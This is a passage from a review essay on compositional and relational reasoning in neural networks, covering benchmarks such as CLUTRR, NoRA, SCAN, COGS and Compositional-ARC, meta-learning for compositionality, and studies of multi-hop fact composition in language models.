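where aᵢⱼ is a learned list of probabilities for the result of combining i with j. Suppose Boyd is Brett's son with probability 0.8 and his nephew with probability 0.2, and Jim is certainly Boyd's son. Jim is then Brett's grandson with probability 0.8 and his great-nephew with probability 0.2. If a second path gives 0.5 for grandson and 0.5 for cousin, one version of EpiGNN multiplies the two lists entry by entry and rescales the result, which leaves only "grandson". (In practice, the entries stand for abstract relations that the model forms in training, not for named ones.) EpiGNN also works backwards from the second person and joins the two halves in the middle, which allows more orders of combination.

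The table gives percentage accuracy on CLUTRR after training on chains of two to four relations. All the models received the relations as input, not the text.

| Model | 5 relations | 10 relations | What the designers built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| R5 | 99 | 98 | Explicit rules and a search for ways to shorten one path |
| EpiGNN | 99 | 98 | A fixed set of abstract relations and a table for combining them |
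| NCRL | 100 | 97 | Repeated merging along one path |
| CTP (best version) | 99 | 95 | Logical proof search with learned rules |
| Edge transformer | 99 | 92 | Attention over triples of people |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 98 | 78 | Reading in sequence |
| Graph attention network | 99 | 68 | Messages between neighbours |

The top five are too close to rank with confidence. The edge transformer's score, for example, has a margin of 7 points either way across ten runs, and several of the other scores come from earlier papers. The models differ more in size and speed. EpiGNN has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the hybrids that Khalid and Schockaert compared it with, and its running time grows only in proportion to the numbers of people and facts. CTPs and R5 were so slow on a larger set of problems that the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes.

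Only R5 and CTPs are plainly symbolic, since they use explicit rules or a proof search, but EpiGNN's design also contains much of the solution. Its average accuracy fell from 99 to 36 per cent when Khalid and Schockaert dropped the requirement that its lists be probabilities, and to 29 per cent when they replaced the formula for combining relations with a more common one. EpiGNN's success therefore depends on a built-in assumption that people can be related in only a fixed number of ways, and that combining any two of these gives a mixture of the same ones.

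*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) takes this assumption further. Its model processes triples of people, as an edge transformer does, but stores only a yes or a no for each relation between each pair. It learned its rules from stories with two relations and then applied them repeatedly. In each of six runs, it learned exactly the 62 rules of CLUTRR and answered all 826 test stories with five to ten relations correctly. It missed only nine short stories, for which CLUTRR's rules imply two different answers.

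The test behind the perfect score on long stories was not entirely blind. Mohsenvand tried four earlier versions of the training procedure on the test stories before settling on the final one, because the validation stories were all short. On one set of training data, those versions scored from 6.7 to 98.8 per cent. They had learned extra, false rules that did little harm on short chains. This is a reason to distrust claims of rule learning based only on short chains.

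### When one path is not enough

GraphLog replaces families with artificial worlds, each with its own relations and rules. Its test graphs are about as large as its training graphs, but its data are noisier than CLUTRR's. On five of its harder worlds, R5 scored between 67 and 84 per cent, EpiGNN between 61 and 91, and the edge transformer between 49 and 82. A suitable design therefore doesn't guarantee the near-perfect scores seen on CLUTRR, even when a single path contains the answer.

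Khalid and Schockaert built another test, STaR, with questions about regions in space and intervals in time. In this test, a single path may leave several answers possible. For example, suppose a wood partly overlaps a marsh, and the marsh lies well inside a park. The wood must then either partly overlap the park or lie within it. Suppose the wood also contains a lake that partly overlaps the park. Part of the wood is then outside the park, so the wood must either partly overlap the park or contain it. Partial overlap is the only relation that fits both paths.

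*Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (2025) describes these as problems with disjunctive rules, whose conclusion is a list of possibilities. R5 and NCRL cannot solve them because they rely on one path. EpiGNN, which combines evidence from several paths, averaged 96 per cent on the spatial problems and 80 per cent on the hardest ones, which have three paths of nine steps each. Edge transformers also did well, though less so on the hardest problems.

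### NoRA: facts off the path

Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, argue that CLUTRR and similar tests favour models with a built-in tendency to follow paths. In CLUTRR, a model never needs a fact about anyone who isn't on a path between the two people in the question. In their example, Ann is Todd's maternal aunt, but a model can work this out only by considering Wes, who isn't on any path between them.

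*Project Auto-World* (2026) gives a similar example. Bob is a parent of Dave and John, and John is a parent of Alice. Dave is male and has no sisters, so Bob has no daughters. John must therefore be male, which makes him Alice's father. The path from John to Alice contains only the relation "parent", so John's sex has to be inferred from the facts about Dave. Dave is not on any path from John to Alice, so R5 and NCRL would never use those facts.

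Das and colleagues published the NoRA test in October 2025. It has 284 rules about family, school, work and home. Each story contains 20 to 50 people and places, and several relations can hold between the same two people. An answer counts as an exact match only if it lists all the relations that hold. Training questions need at most six steps of reasoning and at most two off-path facts, and each main test set exceeds the training set in a chosen respect. Das and colleagues left out R5 and NCRL, which can follow only paths, and CTPs, which are too slow for so many rules. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

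| Test questions | Edge transformer, one relation per pair | Edge transformer, averaged relations | EpiGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training questions | 88.5 | 90.0 | 52.0 |
| More than six steps | 74.1 | 49.3 | 60.4 |
| More ambiguity | 70.3 | 79.0 | 49.1 |
| More steps for each person involved | 24.5 | 78.5 | 15.6 |
| Three or more off-path facts | 6.0 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

When a pair has several stated relations, one of the two edge transformers keeps only one relation, and the other averages the vectors of all of them.

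Edge transformers can probably use some off-path facts, despite their low scores in the bottom row. Das and colleagues tried to balance the training set between questions that needed no off-path facts and questions that needed one or two, and a model could hardly reach 90 per cent on similar questions without handling many that needed off-path facts. The edge transformers failed to generalise from one or two such facts to three or more. Exact match is also a harsh measure, because a model that answers "aunt" but misses "maternal aunt" gets no credit. Under a measure that gives partial credit, the edge transformers scored 41 and 50 instead of 6 and 4.

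The scores on ambiguous questions are misleading in the other direction. In one story, Rob has a single colleague, who is either Sean or Shah. Colleagues live in the same place, and children can't be colleagues. Shah is a child, so the colleague must be Sean, which answers the question of where Rob lives. Another question about the same story can be whether Rob is Daisy's brother. NoRA's measure rates both questions as equally ambiguous, but a model can answer the second without working out who Rob's colleague is. About 94 per cent of the questions in the ambiguity test allowed such a shortcut. The edge transformer got 81 per cent of these right, but only 51 per cent of the 390 that required it to rule out a possibility.

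To address the possibility that the off-path questions required something the training set never taught, Das and colleagues made a second version of NoRA, whose test questions combined parts of training questions. For instance, one training story might state that Ty is Joe's maternal grandmother and use this to reach an answer, while another might show how to infer that someone is a maternal grandmother. Deleting the statement from the first story and adding the facts of the second, with the names matched, gives a test question with four off-path facts, and all the parts of that question were in training. The models still did badly on questions with more off-path facts than they had trained on.

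However, the models failed less badly in another domain that Das and colleagues built, a world of drugs, genes and diseases with only 55 rules. In this world, a drug can treat a disease only if it relieves the disease and has no side effects. EpiGNN scored 77 per cent on the off-path questions, and the edge transformers scored about 49 per cent. EpiGNN had scored close to zero on the off-path questions about families, so the result depends on the rules as well as on the model's design.

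### Searching for graphs that defeat a model

NoRA's designers had to guess what would make a question hard. *Project Auto-World* automates this step by using language models to write programs that generate difficult graphs. The graphs follow NoRA's rules but contain at most eight people or places. Edge transformers trained on graphs from one program correctly answered 92 to 99 per cent of new questions from that program, but only 1 to 59 per cent of questions from other programs. The programs all used the same rules and differed only in the typical shape of their graphs.

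The difficulty seems to come from what the model learns in training, as it did for the looped networks that had both facts but failed to join them. It is unlikely to come from a limit on what the model can represent. *Project Auto-World* cites a proof that edge transformers can in principle express any formula in a logic with three variables and counting, and *Towards Principled Graph Transformers* (2024) attributes this ability to triangular attention.

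More varied training greatly improved accuracy. An edge transformer trained on 13 sources, and then on further graphs chosen to make it fail, scored 86 to 87 per cent on graphs from four separate searches. Models trained on the graphs from just one of these searches scored 50 to 68 per cent. On graphs from a coding agent that kept revising its program to lower accuracy, the broadly trained model scored 57 per cent and the models trained on one search scored 3 or 4 per cent. This agrees with the earlier evidence from SCAN that variety matters, but the remaining errors suggest that the model still hadn't learned to apply the rules in every arrangement. In one of the comparisons, every model failed on a problem with only five people, which required inferring an off-path fact, that someone was female, before using it.

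### Language models given the rules

Das and colleagues also tested OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, giving them all of NoRA's rules and two worked examples. They used only unambiguous questions with a single best answer. o3 was nearly perfect when it needed no off-path facts. With three off-path facts, its accuracy dropped sharply, and it answered none of the seven-step questions correctly. o4-mini did slightly worse than o3 overall.

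Unfamiliar rules probably don't explain the failures, since o4-mini stated a rule's conclusion correctly 96 per cent of the time when the researchers gave it the conditions. o3 solved its few very long problems with a shortcut. NoRA has no direct rule that a sibling's sibling is a sibling, so proving it takes at least four steps, but o3 already treated it as a rule. Every question o3 solved that required more than nine steps contained this pattern. Some of the failures may be minor, because a true but less specific answer, such as "aunt" for "maternal aunt", counted as wrong.

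Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested here, but their scores come from CLUTRR, which requires reasoning only over paths. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024, later updated), as cited by Mohsenvand, reports that GPT-5 got 73.2 per cent of the stories right when asked directly. In *Reason Popper-ly* (2026), which uses learned logical rules to find and repair mistakes in a model's written reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 75 per cent on stories with eight to ten relations. Neither figure shows how these models would do on NoRA.

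Some errors on CLUTRR are not failures of reasoning. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) separates out the questions whose official answer doesn't follow in real families. A model that allows for other possible relations is marked wrong on these questions. For example, if Boyd is only Frank's half-brother, Brett may not be Boyd's father, and Jim may not be Brett's grandson.

### How much of the solution the designers supplied

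The near-perfect CLUTRR scores show that a model can handle long chains once it has the right rules for combining pairs of relations and a procedure for applying them repeatedly. They don't show that a network would find that procedure on its own. Mohsenvand's model had to learn which of CLUTRR's 20 relations results from combining two others, but its design already specified that each rule combines two relations into one and that the model should apply the rules repeatedly. EpiGNN did poorly without its built-in assumptions, which also suggests that success on these tasks depends on structure supplied by the design.

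Fodor and Pylyshyn would count this as implementing a symbolic system. Mohsenvand notes that if such a model's tests respond only to the presence of facts, its repeated steps amount to running a program in Datalog, a standard language for logical rules. A supporter of the connectionist account can reply that the model learned its rules from examples. That is not enough to distinguish the two accounts, because inductive logic programming, an older and fully symbolic method, also learns rules from examples and can chain them without limit.

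The network's contribution should be clearer when the input is messy. When Mohsenvand replaced the graphs with the stories' text, read by a language model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 99 to 35 per cent. The language model identified 89 per cent of the stated relations correctly, but it also produced a relation for 31 per cent of the pairs that the story didn't relate, and one false relation could cause errors throughout the family. Storing degrees of confidence instead of yes or no raised accuracy to 56.5 per cent, and training a small part of the reader on the final answers raised it to 64.6. The language model alone, reasoning step by step, scored 33.3. The gains came from handling uncertainty, which a purely symbolic program does not do by itself.

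A stronger test of a hybrid would use rules of a form its designers did not have in mind. Edge transformers have done best on such tests so far, since the same design did well on CLUTRR and STaR and reached 87.4 per cent on COGS, the best result at the time. EpiGNN, designed around the kind of reasoning that STaR requires, answered only about half of NoRA's familiar questions correctly.

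## Experiments that train a network on many small composition tasks

EpiGNN and Mohsenvand's model did well on family relations because their designs already contained the form of the rules. Meta-learning instead relies on the training tasks, each of which has its own words and rules. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used one such method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). They reported that it made an ordinary transformer about as systematic as people, and presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Critics have since found queries that the network gets wrong even though it can answer each part of them.

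### One episode

Each training problem, or episode, has an invented language whose phrases stand for rows of coloured circles. The network receives some study examples and a query as a single input, and has to output the colours for the query. The study examples might include these:

| Words | Colours |
|---|---|
| dax | RED |
| wif | GREEN |
| lug | BLUE |
| zup | YELLOW |
| dax fep | RED RED RED |
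| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN |
| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | BLUE GREEN RED GREEN |

The first four words name colours, and the other three are function words. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times. "Blicket" puts the colour on its right between two copies of the colour on its left. "Kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it, and the last example shows that it applies after the other two.

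Suppose the query is "zup fep kiki lug", which uses "zup" in a combination for the first time. The answer takes three steps:

1. "Zup fep" gives YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW.
2. "Lug" gives BLUE.
3. "Kiki" swaps the two, which gives BLUE YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW.

The next episode has a different grammar. "Lug" might now be a function word that outputs the colours of the words on its right, left, right, left and left. If "dax" is now pink and "wif" is still green, "dax lug wif" gives GREEN PINK GREEN PINK PINK. A network that memorised "lug" as blue would get this wrong, so training favours weights that let the network infer word meanings from the study examples.

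Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 episodes. They also trained it to reproduce the study examples, which taught it to look things up in them. They then froze the weights and tested the network on the grammar in the table, which they had kept out of training. The best of ten training runs answered every query correctly, and they report an average of 92.9 per cent. A transformer of the same design trained only on the 14 study examples answered none of the queries correctly.

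### The first version

Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, introduced the method with a recurrent network that stored the study examples in an external memory. Lake made episodes from SCAN by shuffling the meanings of "jump", "run", "walk" and "look", so that "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next. Lake trained the network on 23 of the 24 possible assignments and tested it on the correct one, with only the four single words as study examples. The network carried out 99.95 per cent of the longer "jump" commands, compared with 0.03 per cent for the same network without the memory and the episodes.

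Some of the 23 assignments still gave "jump" its correct meaning while scrambling the other words. In a stricter test, Lake added 20 new verbs and actions and never paired "jump" with JUMP in training. Accuracy was still 98.71 per cent, against 12.26 per cent for an ordinary network with the same larger vocabulary. However, the shuffling reveals that "jump" behaves like "walk", which SCAN's original training set does not establish.

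### How closely the network matched people

Lake and Baroni gave the 14 study examples and ten queries to 25 people, who could look at the examples throughout. The network's figures in the table come from answers sampled according to the probabilities it assigned them, not from its single most probable answer to each query.

| Percentage | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7 | 82.4 |
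| Correct answers longer than any study example | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Errors that gave one colour per word | 24.4 | 56.3 |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the word order | 23.3 | 13.8 |

People who give one colour per word treat "fep" or "kiki" as the name of a colour. People who keep the word order answer, for example, YELLOW RED to "zup kiki dax" when the correct answer is RED YELLOW. The same habits appeared when 29 other people guessed the meanings of seven invented phrases without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them gave one colour per word, kept the colours in word order and never used the same answer twice.

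The close match in overall accuracy is weak evidence, because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make mistakes at about the human rate. They replaced the correct answer to 20 per cent of the training queries with either a word-by-word translation or the result of a misapplied rule. A symbolic program with the grammar built in, which made the same kinds of mistake, predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The network did clearly better only on the seven phrases without examples, for which they had trained it on other participants' answers.

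A further experiment tested whether the network's human-like preferences carried over to new situations. People usually assume that a new word has a new meaning, but they relaxed this assumption when the examples had already violated it or when many colours were available. Their answers followed it 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the network's. The network had learned the preference from its training data, but not the circumstances in which people set it aside.

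### Results on SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni made episodes for the two established benchmarks, SCAN and COGS, by shuffling word meanings, as Lake had done. Errors on SCAN's "jump" commands fell from 99.27 per cent with ordinary training to 0.22 per cent. On the 18 kinds of COGS item that test words in new positions, they fell from 6.08 to 0.87 per cent. Lake and Baroni shuffled meanings within groups, such as 406 common nouns or 21 verbs in the infinitive, so they in effect told the network which words were interchangeable. They suggest that a learner could discover such groups from how words are distributed in sentences.

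The network got every test item wrong on SCAN's length split and on the three kinds of COGS item with new sentence structures. This is unsurprising, since swapping words gives a network no practice with longer or differently structured sentences.

### Moving shapes on a grid

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to pictures. Each picture is a ten-by-ten grid with one or two coloured objects, which can be moved, rotated, mirrored, extended or recoloured. In one episode, objects of a certain shape might rotate clockwise, objects of a certain colour might move right, and objects with a certain neighbour might extend to the left. The study examples show each of these changes alone and in pairs, with two examples of each. The query has an object with all three features, so the network must apply all three changes.

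The researchers also withheld some combinations of three changes from training. For example, a network might practise moving, rotating and mirroring together, and then be tested on moving, rotating and extending. The table gives the percentage of grids that each model got exactly right. In the easier task, the study examples showed the same combination of three changes as the query.

| Model | Same combination shown | Only single changes and pairs shown |
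|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained with MLC | 99.9 | 78.3 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning setting | 64.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1 | 2.7 |
| Specialised puzzle model | 95.7 | 0.7 |
| Same puzzle model, trained further on the study examples | – | 78.2 |

The small transformer has 5.7 million weights, while the specialised model, part of the winning entry in a 2024 puzzle competition, has 8 billion. When Mondorf and colleagues divided the data in four different ways, the small model averaged 86.7 per cent. Newer models have superseded o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison was also uneven, because the small model had been trained on almost 83,000 episodes of this puzzle and the three general-purpose models had not. In the last two rows, further training on the study examples raised the specialised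 model's score from 0.7 to 78.2 per cent, which suggests how much such training matters.

The small model relied heavily on the pairs. Removing the examples of single changes lowered its average accuracy from 86.7 to 75.3 per cent, while removing the pairs lowered it to 21 per cent, with large differences between the four divisions. Mondorf and colleagues think going straight from one change to three is simply harder. A less favourable reading is that the model extends combinations it has seen but has trouble building them from their parts.

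### A new combination in a familiar kind of task

Russin and colleagues distinguish two levels of learning in these experiments. The outer level changes the network's weights over many episodes. The inner level happens as the trained network reads the study examples and answers the query, with its weights fixed. The combination "zup fep" is new at the inner level, but the outer level has already trained the network on thousands of similar episodes that also asked for a new combination.

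The main objection to MLC is that the network only generalises from training episodes to similar test episodes, which neural networks can usually do. Lake and Baroni say the method should not be expected to work on episodes unlike those in training. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) compared the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni used to validate the network with the training grammars. In 178 of them, the three function words had rules whose forms had already occurred together in training. Another 21 combined familiar forms in new sets, and only one contained a new form.

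Russin and colleagues reply that human systematicity may have the same origin. People may handle new combinations only in domains for which evolution or earlier learning has prepared them. If so, a network's failure on unfamiliar kinds of episode doesn't show that it is a bad model of people. Lake and Baroni similarly suggest that children become more systematic through practice with new words, although they don't think children train on anything like thousands of related grammars.

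In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) point out that the people in the experiment did the task without any such training. But those people had used language all their lives, so this does not refute Russin and colleagues. A better test would be to give people the kinds of rule on which the network fails. Willkomm and colleagues note that human performance on their hardest items is still unknown.

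Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that Lake and Baroni describe systematic behaviour without giving the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for. MLC offers part of an explanation. Because "dax" has a different meaning in every training episode, the network can't learn a fixed colour for it, so we would expect it to treat colour words alike. But this explains only how the network handles features that vary between episodes, and its failures mostly concern features that stayed the same.

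### Where the trained network fails

Lake and Baroni tested the network on 26 rules that had never occurred in training, and it applied them correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. These rules were new arrangements of the same elements used in the training rules, such as right, right, right, left, right, right, left, right. Goodale and Mascarenhas made a seemingly smaller change, varying how many times "fep" repeats a colour. The network could learn to repeat a colour between two and eight times, with accuracy falling as the number rose, but not once or nine times. Every training rule had produced between two and eight items. When they trained a new network without any rules that produced four items, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although its training had included rules that produced fewer items and rules that produced more.

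Willkomm and colleagues found the same contrast in networks they trained themselves. Their transformer scored 95 per cent on rules that paired familiar parts in a new way, but only 13 to 45 per cent when a function word appeared in an unfamiliar position, took three arguments or ignored one of its two arguments. In another test, the study examples together implied that "dax" meant BLUE YELLOW. The network reproduced all the examples but answered "dax" with a single colour, because every colour word in training had stood for exactly one colour.

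Those failures fall within the limits that Lake and Baroni had stated, but others do not. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) had already argued that the network did not compose reliably. Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested the version that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic on 100 random queries in the original test grammar, trying each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none. Query length may explain some of the errors, since Willkomm and colleagues' transformer fell from 98.4 per cent on two-word queries to 64.5 per cent on eight-word ones, all within the trained range.

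Length cannot explain every failure. Using the words in the table, the network could answer "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but when "dax" replaced the first "zup", it was right for only 46 per cent of the assignments, or 64 per cent when the study examples were shuffled. With the examples in their usual order, accuracy also varied with the colour assigned to "zup", from 16 per cent for yellow to 62 per cent for green, which would not happen if the network treated words as arbitrary labels.

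The most damaging result concerns two function words that join the phrases on either side of them: f reverses the phrases' order and g keeps it. Willkomm and colleagues gave their transformer study examples that determined how the two combine, and it reproduced all of them. They then gave it a query that used f, g and f again, and tested the query's inner and outer parts separately. The transformer got both parts right in 98.8 per cent of cases but never got the whole query right. About 80 per cent of its answers to the whole query were the ones that three uses of f would give. With g, f and g, it got both parts right every time and the whole query right 2.6 per cent of the time.

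Three-rule queries were uncommon in training, where about three quarters of queries used one function word or none. But the transformer answered queries with three uses of f perfectly, so the number of rules did not cause the failure. Training on more varied episodes might remove the failure or only move it to combinations that are still rare.

### Does ordinary training have the same effect?

Language models also learn from examples in their prompts, an ability called in-context learning. Russin and colleagues liken pretraining to meta-learning because predicting the next word often requires a model to learn something new from the preceding text and use it. If they are right, pretraining supplies the episodes without anyone having to design them. Lake and Baroni's test of GPT-4, a 2023 model since superseded, gave mixed support. GPT-4 answered 58 per cent of the queries correctly when the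 examples were ordered from short to long, but 14 per cent when the order was random.

Experiments with controlled training data give clearer evidence. In *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Han and Padó (2024) joined randomly ordered training examples into long sequences and trained a transformer to predict each answer from the examples before it. Unlike Lake, they did not tell the transformer which words were interchangeable. On three SCAN splits with high compound divergence, accuracy rose from 20–26 per cent to 51–60 per cent. Randomly swapping the output symbols between sequences, which makes memorising harder, raised accuracy to 71 and 75 per cent on two of the splits but lowered it to 39 per cent on the third. On COGS, accuracy rose from 52 to 76 per cent, still below the 80 per cent of a well-tuned transformer with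 ordinary training. GPT-2, an early pretrained language model, also improved on SCAN with this training, so its pretraining had not supplied the whole benefit.

The order of examples can affect how well such networks perform. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a meta-trained network that handled new combinations of colours and animals. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

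In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) studied when a network uses the parts of a calculation to solve the whole. The task was to find the remainder when b raised to the power aˣ is divided by 59. With a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3, the inner step gives 8, and 6⁸ leaves a remainder of 4. The network had to infer a and b from examples, and it was tested on pairs of a and b that had not appeared together in training. Some networks trained on sequences that showed powers of a, then powers of b, and then the combined calculation. Others trained on sequences that never contained both the parts and the combination.

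Networks of the first kind made far fewer errors on the first combined question, before they had seen any combined example. Most of them failed when the earlier examples used different values of a and b from the combined ones, which shows that they relied on the parts. But with only four examples of each part and 16 of the combination, a network also learned directly from the combined examples and could improve even when the parts were wrong. The same architecture therefore composed more when its training data more often made composing the easier way to reach the answer.

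## Tests of pretrained language models on stored and stated relations

If Russin and colleagues are right that pretraining resembles meta-learning, a pretrained language model should have had plenty of practice combining facts. Its success on two-hop questions depends heavily on whether the facts are stored in its weights or stated in the prompt.

### The compositionality gap

A model shows a compositionality gap when it knows both facts behind a two-hop question but gets the question wrong. The size of the gap is

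gap = 1 − P(two-hop answer right | both single-fact answers right).

For example, if a model knows both facts behind each of 100 two-hop questions but answers only 60 of the questions correctly, its gap is 40 per cent.

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. Karmim and colleagues report that Press's team found the gap even in models with as many as 175 billion parameters.

### Practice during pretraining

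To find out where the gap comes from, Karmim and colleagues controlled all of their models' training text. They invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They then pretrained small GPT-2-type language models on short biographies of everyone. For half of the people, the text also included combined facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The other half never appeared in a combined fact, even as somebody's friend.

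The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on two-hop questions about three quarters of the exposed people. The table gives each model's accuracy (%) on two-hop questions about the remaining exposed people and about the unexposed half.

| Combined facts in the pretraining text | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2 | 2 |
| Sentences that leave the friend unnamed | 54 | 1 |
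| The same in a compact database format | 71 | 1 |
| Named and unnamed, in both formats | 76 | 1 |

Sentences that name the friend probably failed on their own because they require no composition. In "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", the model can predict "Ashford" from "Delia Crane" alone.

The 76 per cent may overstate how well the model combines facts. The combined sentences covered all the exposed people, including those in the test, so the model may have memorised some of the answers. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at about 1 per cent even for exposed people, which also suggests the model had not learned a reusable procedure. On questions where it had learned both facts, the best model got 60 per cent right for exposed people and none right for unexposed people. Without combined facts in pretraining, larger models did no better on unexposed people,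 although the largest had only 774 million parameters.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained eight-layer transformers on the kind of artificial graph that Wang and colleagues had used, and saw the same failure when the second fact had appeared only on its own. In their explanation, when such a network recalls a single fact, its lower layers already find the answer, and its upper layers only have to pass it on to the output. Learning that Beth was born in York therefore gives the upper layers no practice in getting from Beth to York.

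Two results support this explanation. A linear formula predicted the final layer's vector from the middle layer's almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the neglected facts, which they supplied as internal vectors instead of words. Accuracy on the questions the network had previously got wrong rose substantially, although the training included no new two-hop examples.

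Reusing the same layers for both steps also worked, as it had in the earlier experiments with looped models. On ordinary sentences about real entities, two networks that did this scored 74 and 79 per cent when only the second fact was missing from the two-hop training examples, and 62 and 66 per cent when both were missing.

### Facts added after pretraining

Researchers rarely control a large model's pretraining, but they can add invented facts by fine-tuning. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) did this with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. This agrees with the experiments on exposure if the real facts had already served as steps in longer inferences during pretraining, but nobody outside the companies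 that trained the models can check this.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, compared how well Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B (both 2024) and Qwen3-8B (2025) used old and new facts. For example, Shi taught a model that a person had become a citizen of Japan, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models recalled the new facts at least 97 per cent of the time and knew 86 to 91 per cent of the second facts, such as who Japan's head of state is. Even so, they answered only about 30 per cent of 213 two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54 per cent when the same questions relied on the original facts.

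In a quarter to a half of their errors, the fine-tuned models gave the bridge as the answer, such as "Japan" instead of its head of state. They had learned to produce the word, but their internal vector for "the person's country" was no closer to their usual vector for Japan than before fine-tuning. Shi then added a term to the training loss that pulls the first vector towards the second. Accuracy rose to between 62 and 71 per cent, higher than for the original facts, although the training included no two-hop questions. As with DiscoLoop, the model could already carry out the second step, but the bridge reached that step in the wrong form.

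These scores are somewhat generous, since Shi seems to have counted a question as correct if the model got either of two wordings right. On the direct question alone, Qwen2.5-7B scored 48 per cent on new facts with the modified training and 40 per cent on its original facts.

### Longer chains in newer models

Scores on natural facts also depend on how easy the answers are to guess. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions for which the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time. One question was who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The element and the winner probably seldom appear together in training data. The models had to answer at once, without writing any steps. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

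| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60 | 34 |

All the models were at or near chance on four steps. GPT-4 scored far lower here than Shi's much smaller models did on their original facts, which shows that scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 per cent when Greenblatt kept only facts that seemed better known, so some of its errors probably came from weak knowledge of the facts rather than a failure to combine them.

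The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. Without this filler, Opus 4 scored 17 per cent on two-step questions and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 per cent. The filler gives the network more positions at which to compute but carries no information about the question. Gemini's scores are less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off its written reasoning and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong.

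Models did much better when neither fact depended on the other. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two stored numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) was right 86 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent. When they also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, they scored 7 and 36 per cent. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' small transformers could compare two entities using facts that they could not chain.

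In September 2026, Subramani found in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* that OpenAI's new model could follow longer chains. To answer one question, a model has to identify the inventor that Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace Belgrade with the last national capital down the Danube, then the Danube with the longest river through Ulm, and finally Ulm with Albert Einstein's birthplace. The table gives results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, in per cent.

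| Starting point | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 |
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20 | 0 |

Einstein's birthplace is a well-known fact, so Astra's fall from 62 to 20 per cent suggests a limit on how many steps it can combine, not a gap in its knowledge. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The study was informal and used 24 prompts, each run 20 to 50 times. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning on any run. Subramani had just written many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised their answers, although it may have skipped a step in some.

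### When the prompt states the facts

In a standard transformer, a stored fact may be missing from the layers that carry out the second step. Stating the facts in the prompt avoids this problem, because every layer can attend to the text. It also guarantees that the model has the facts, and if the names are invented, the model cannot have memorised the answer.

Greenblatt compared the two settings fairly directly by giving Opus 4.5 a table for each step, such as a list of Nobel laureates by year. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered every two-step and three-step question correctly and more than 75 per cent of the four-step ones, again without writing any steps. When it relied on stored facts, it did worse than Opus 4, which answered 31 per cent of two-step questions correctly. The tables also remove much of the difficulty, since each step becomes a search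 for a matching string.

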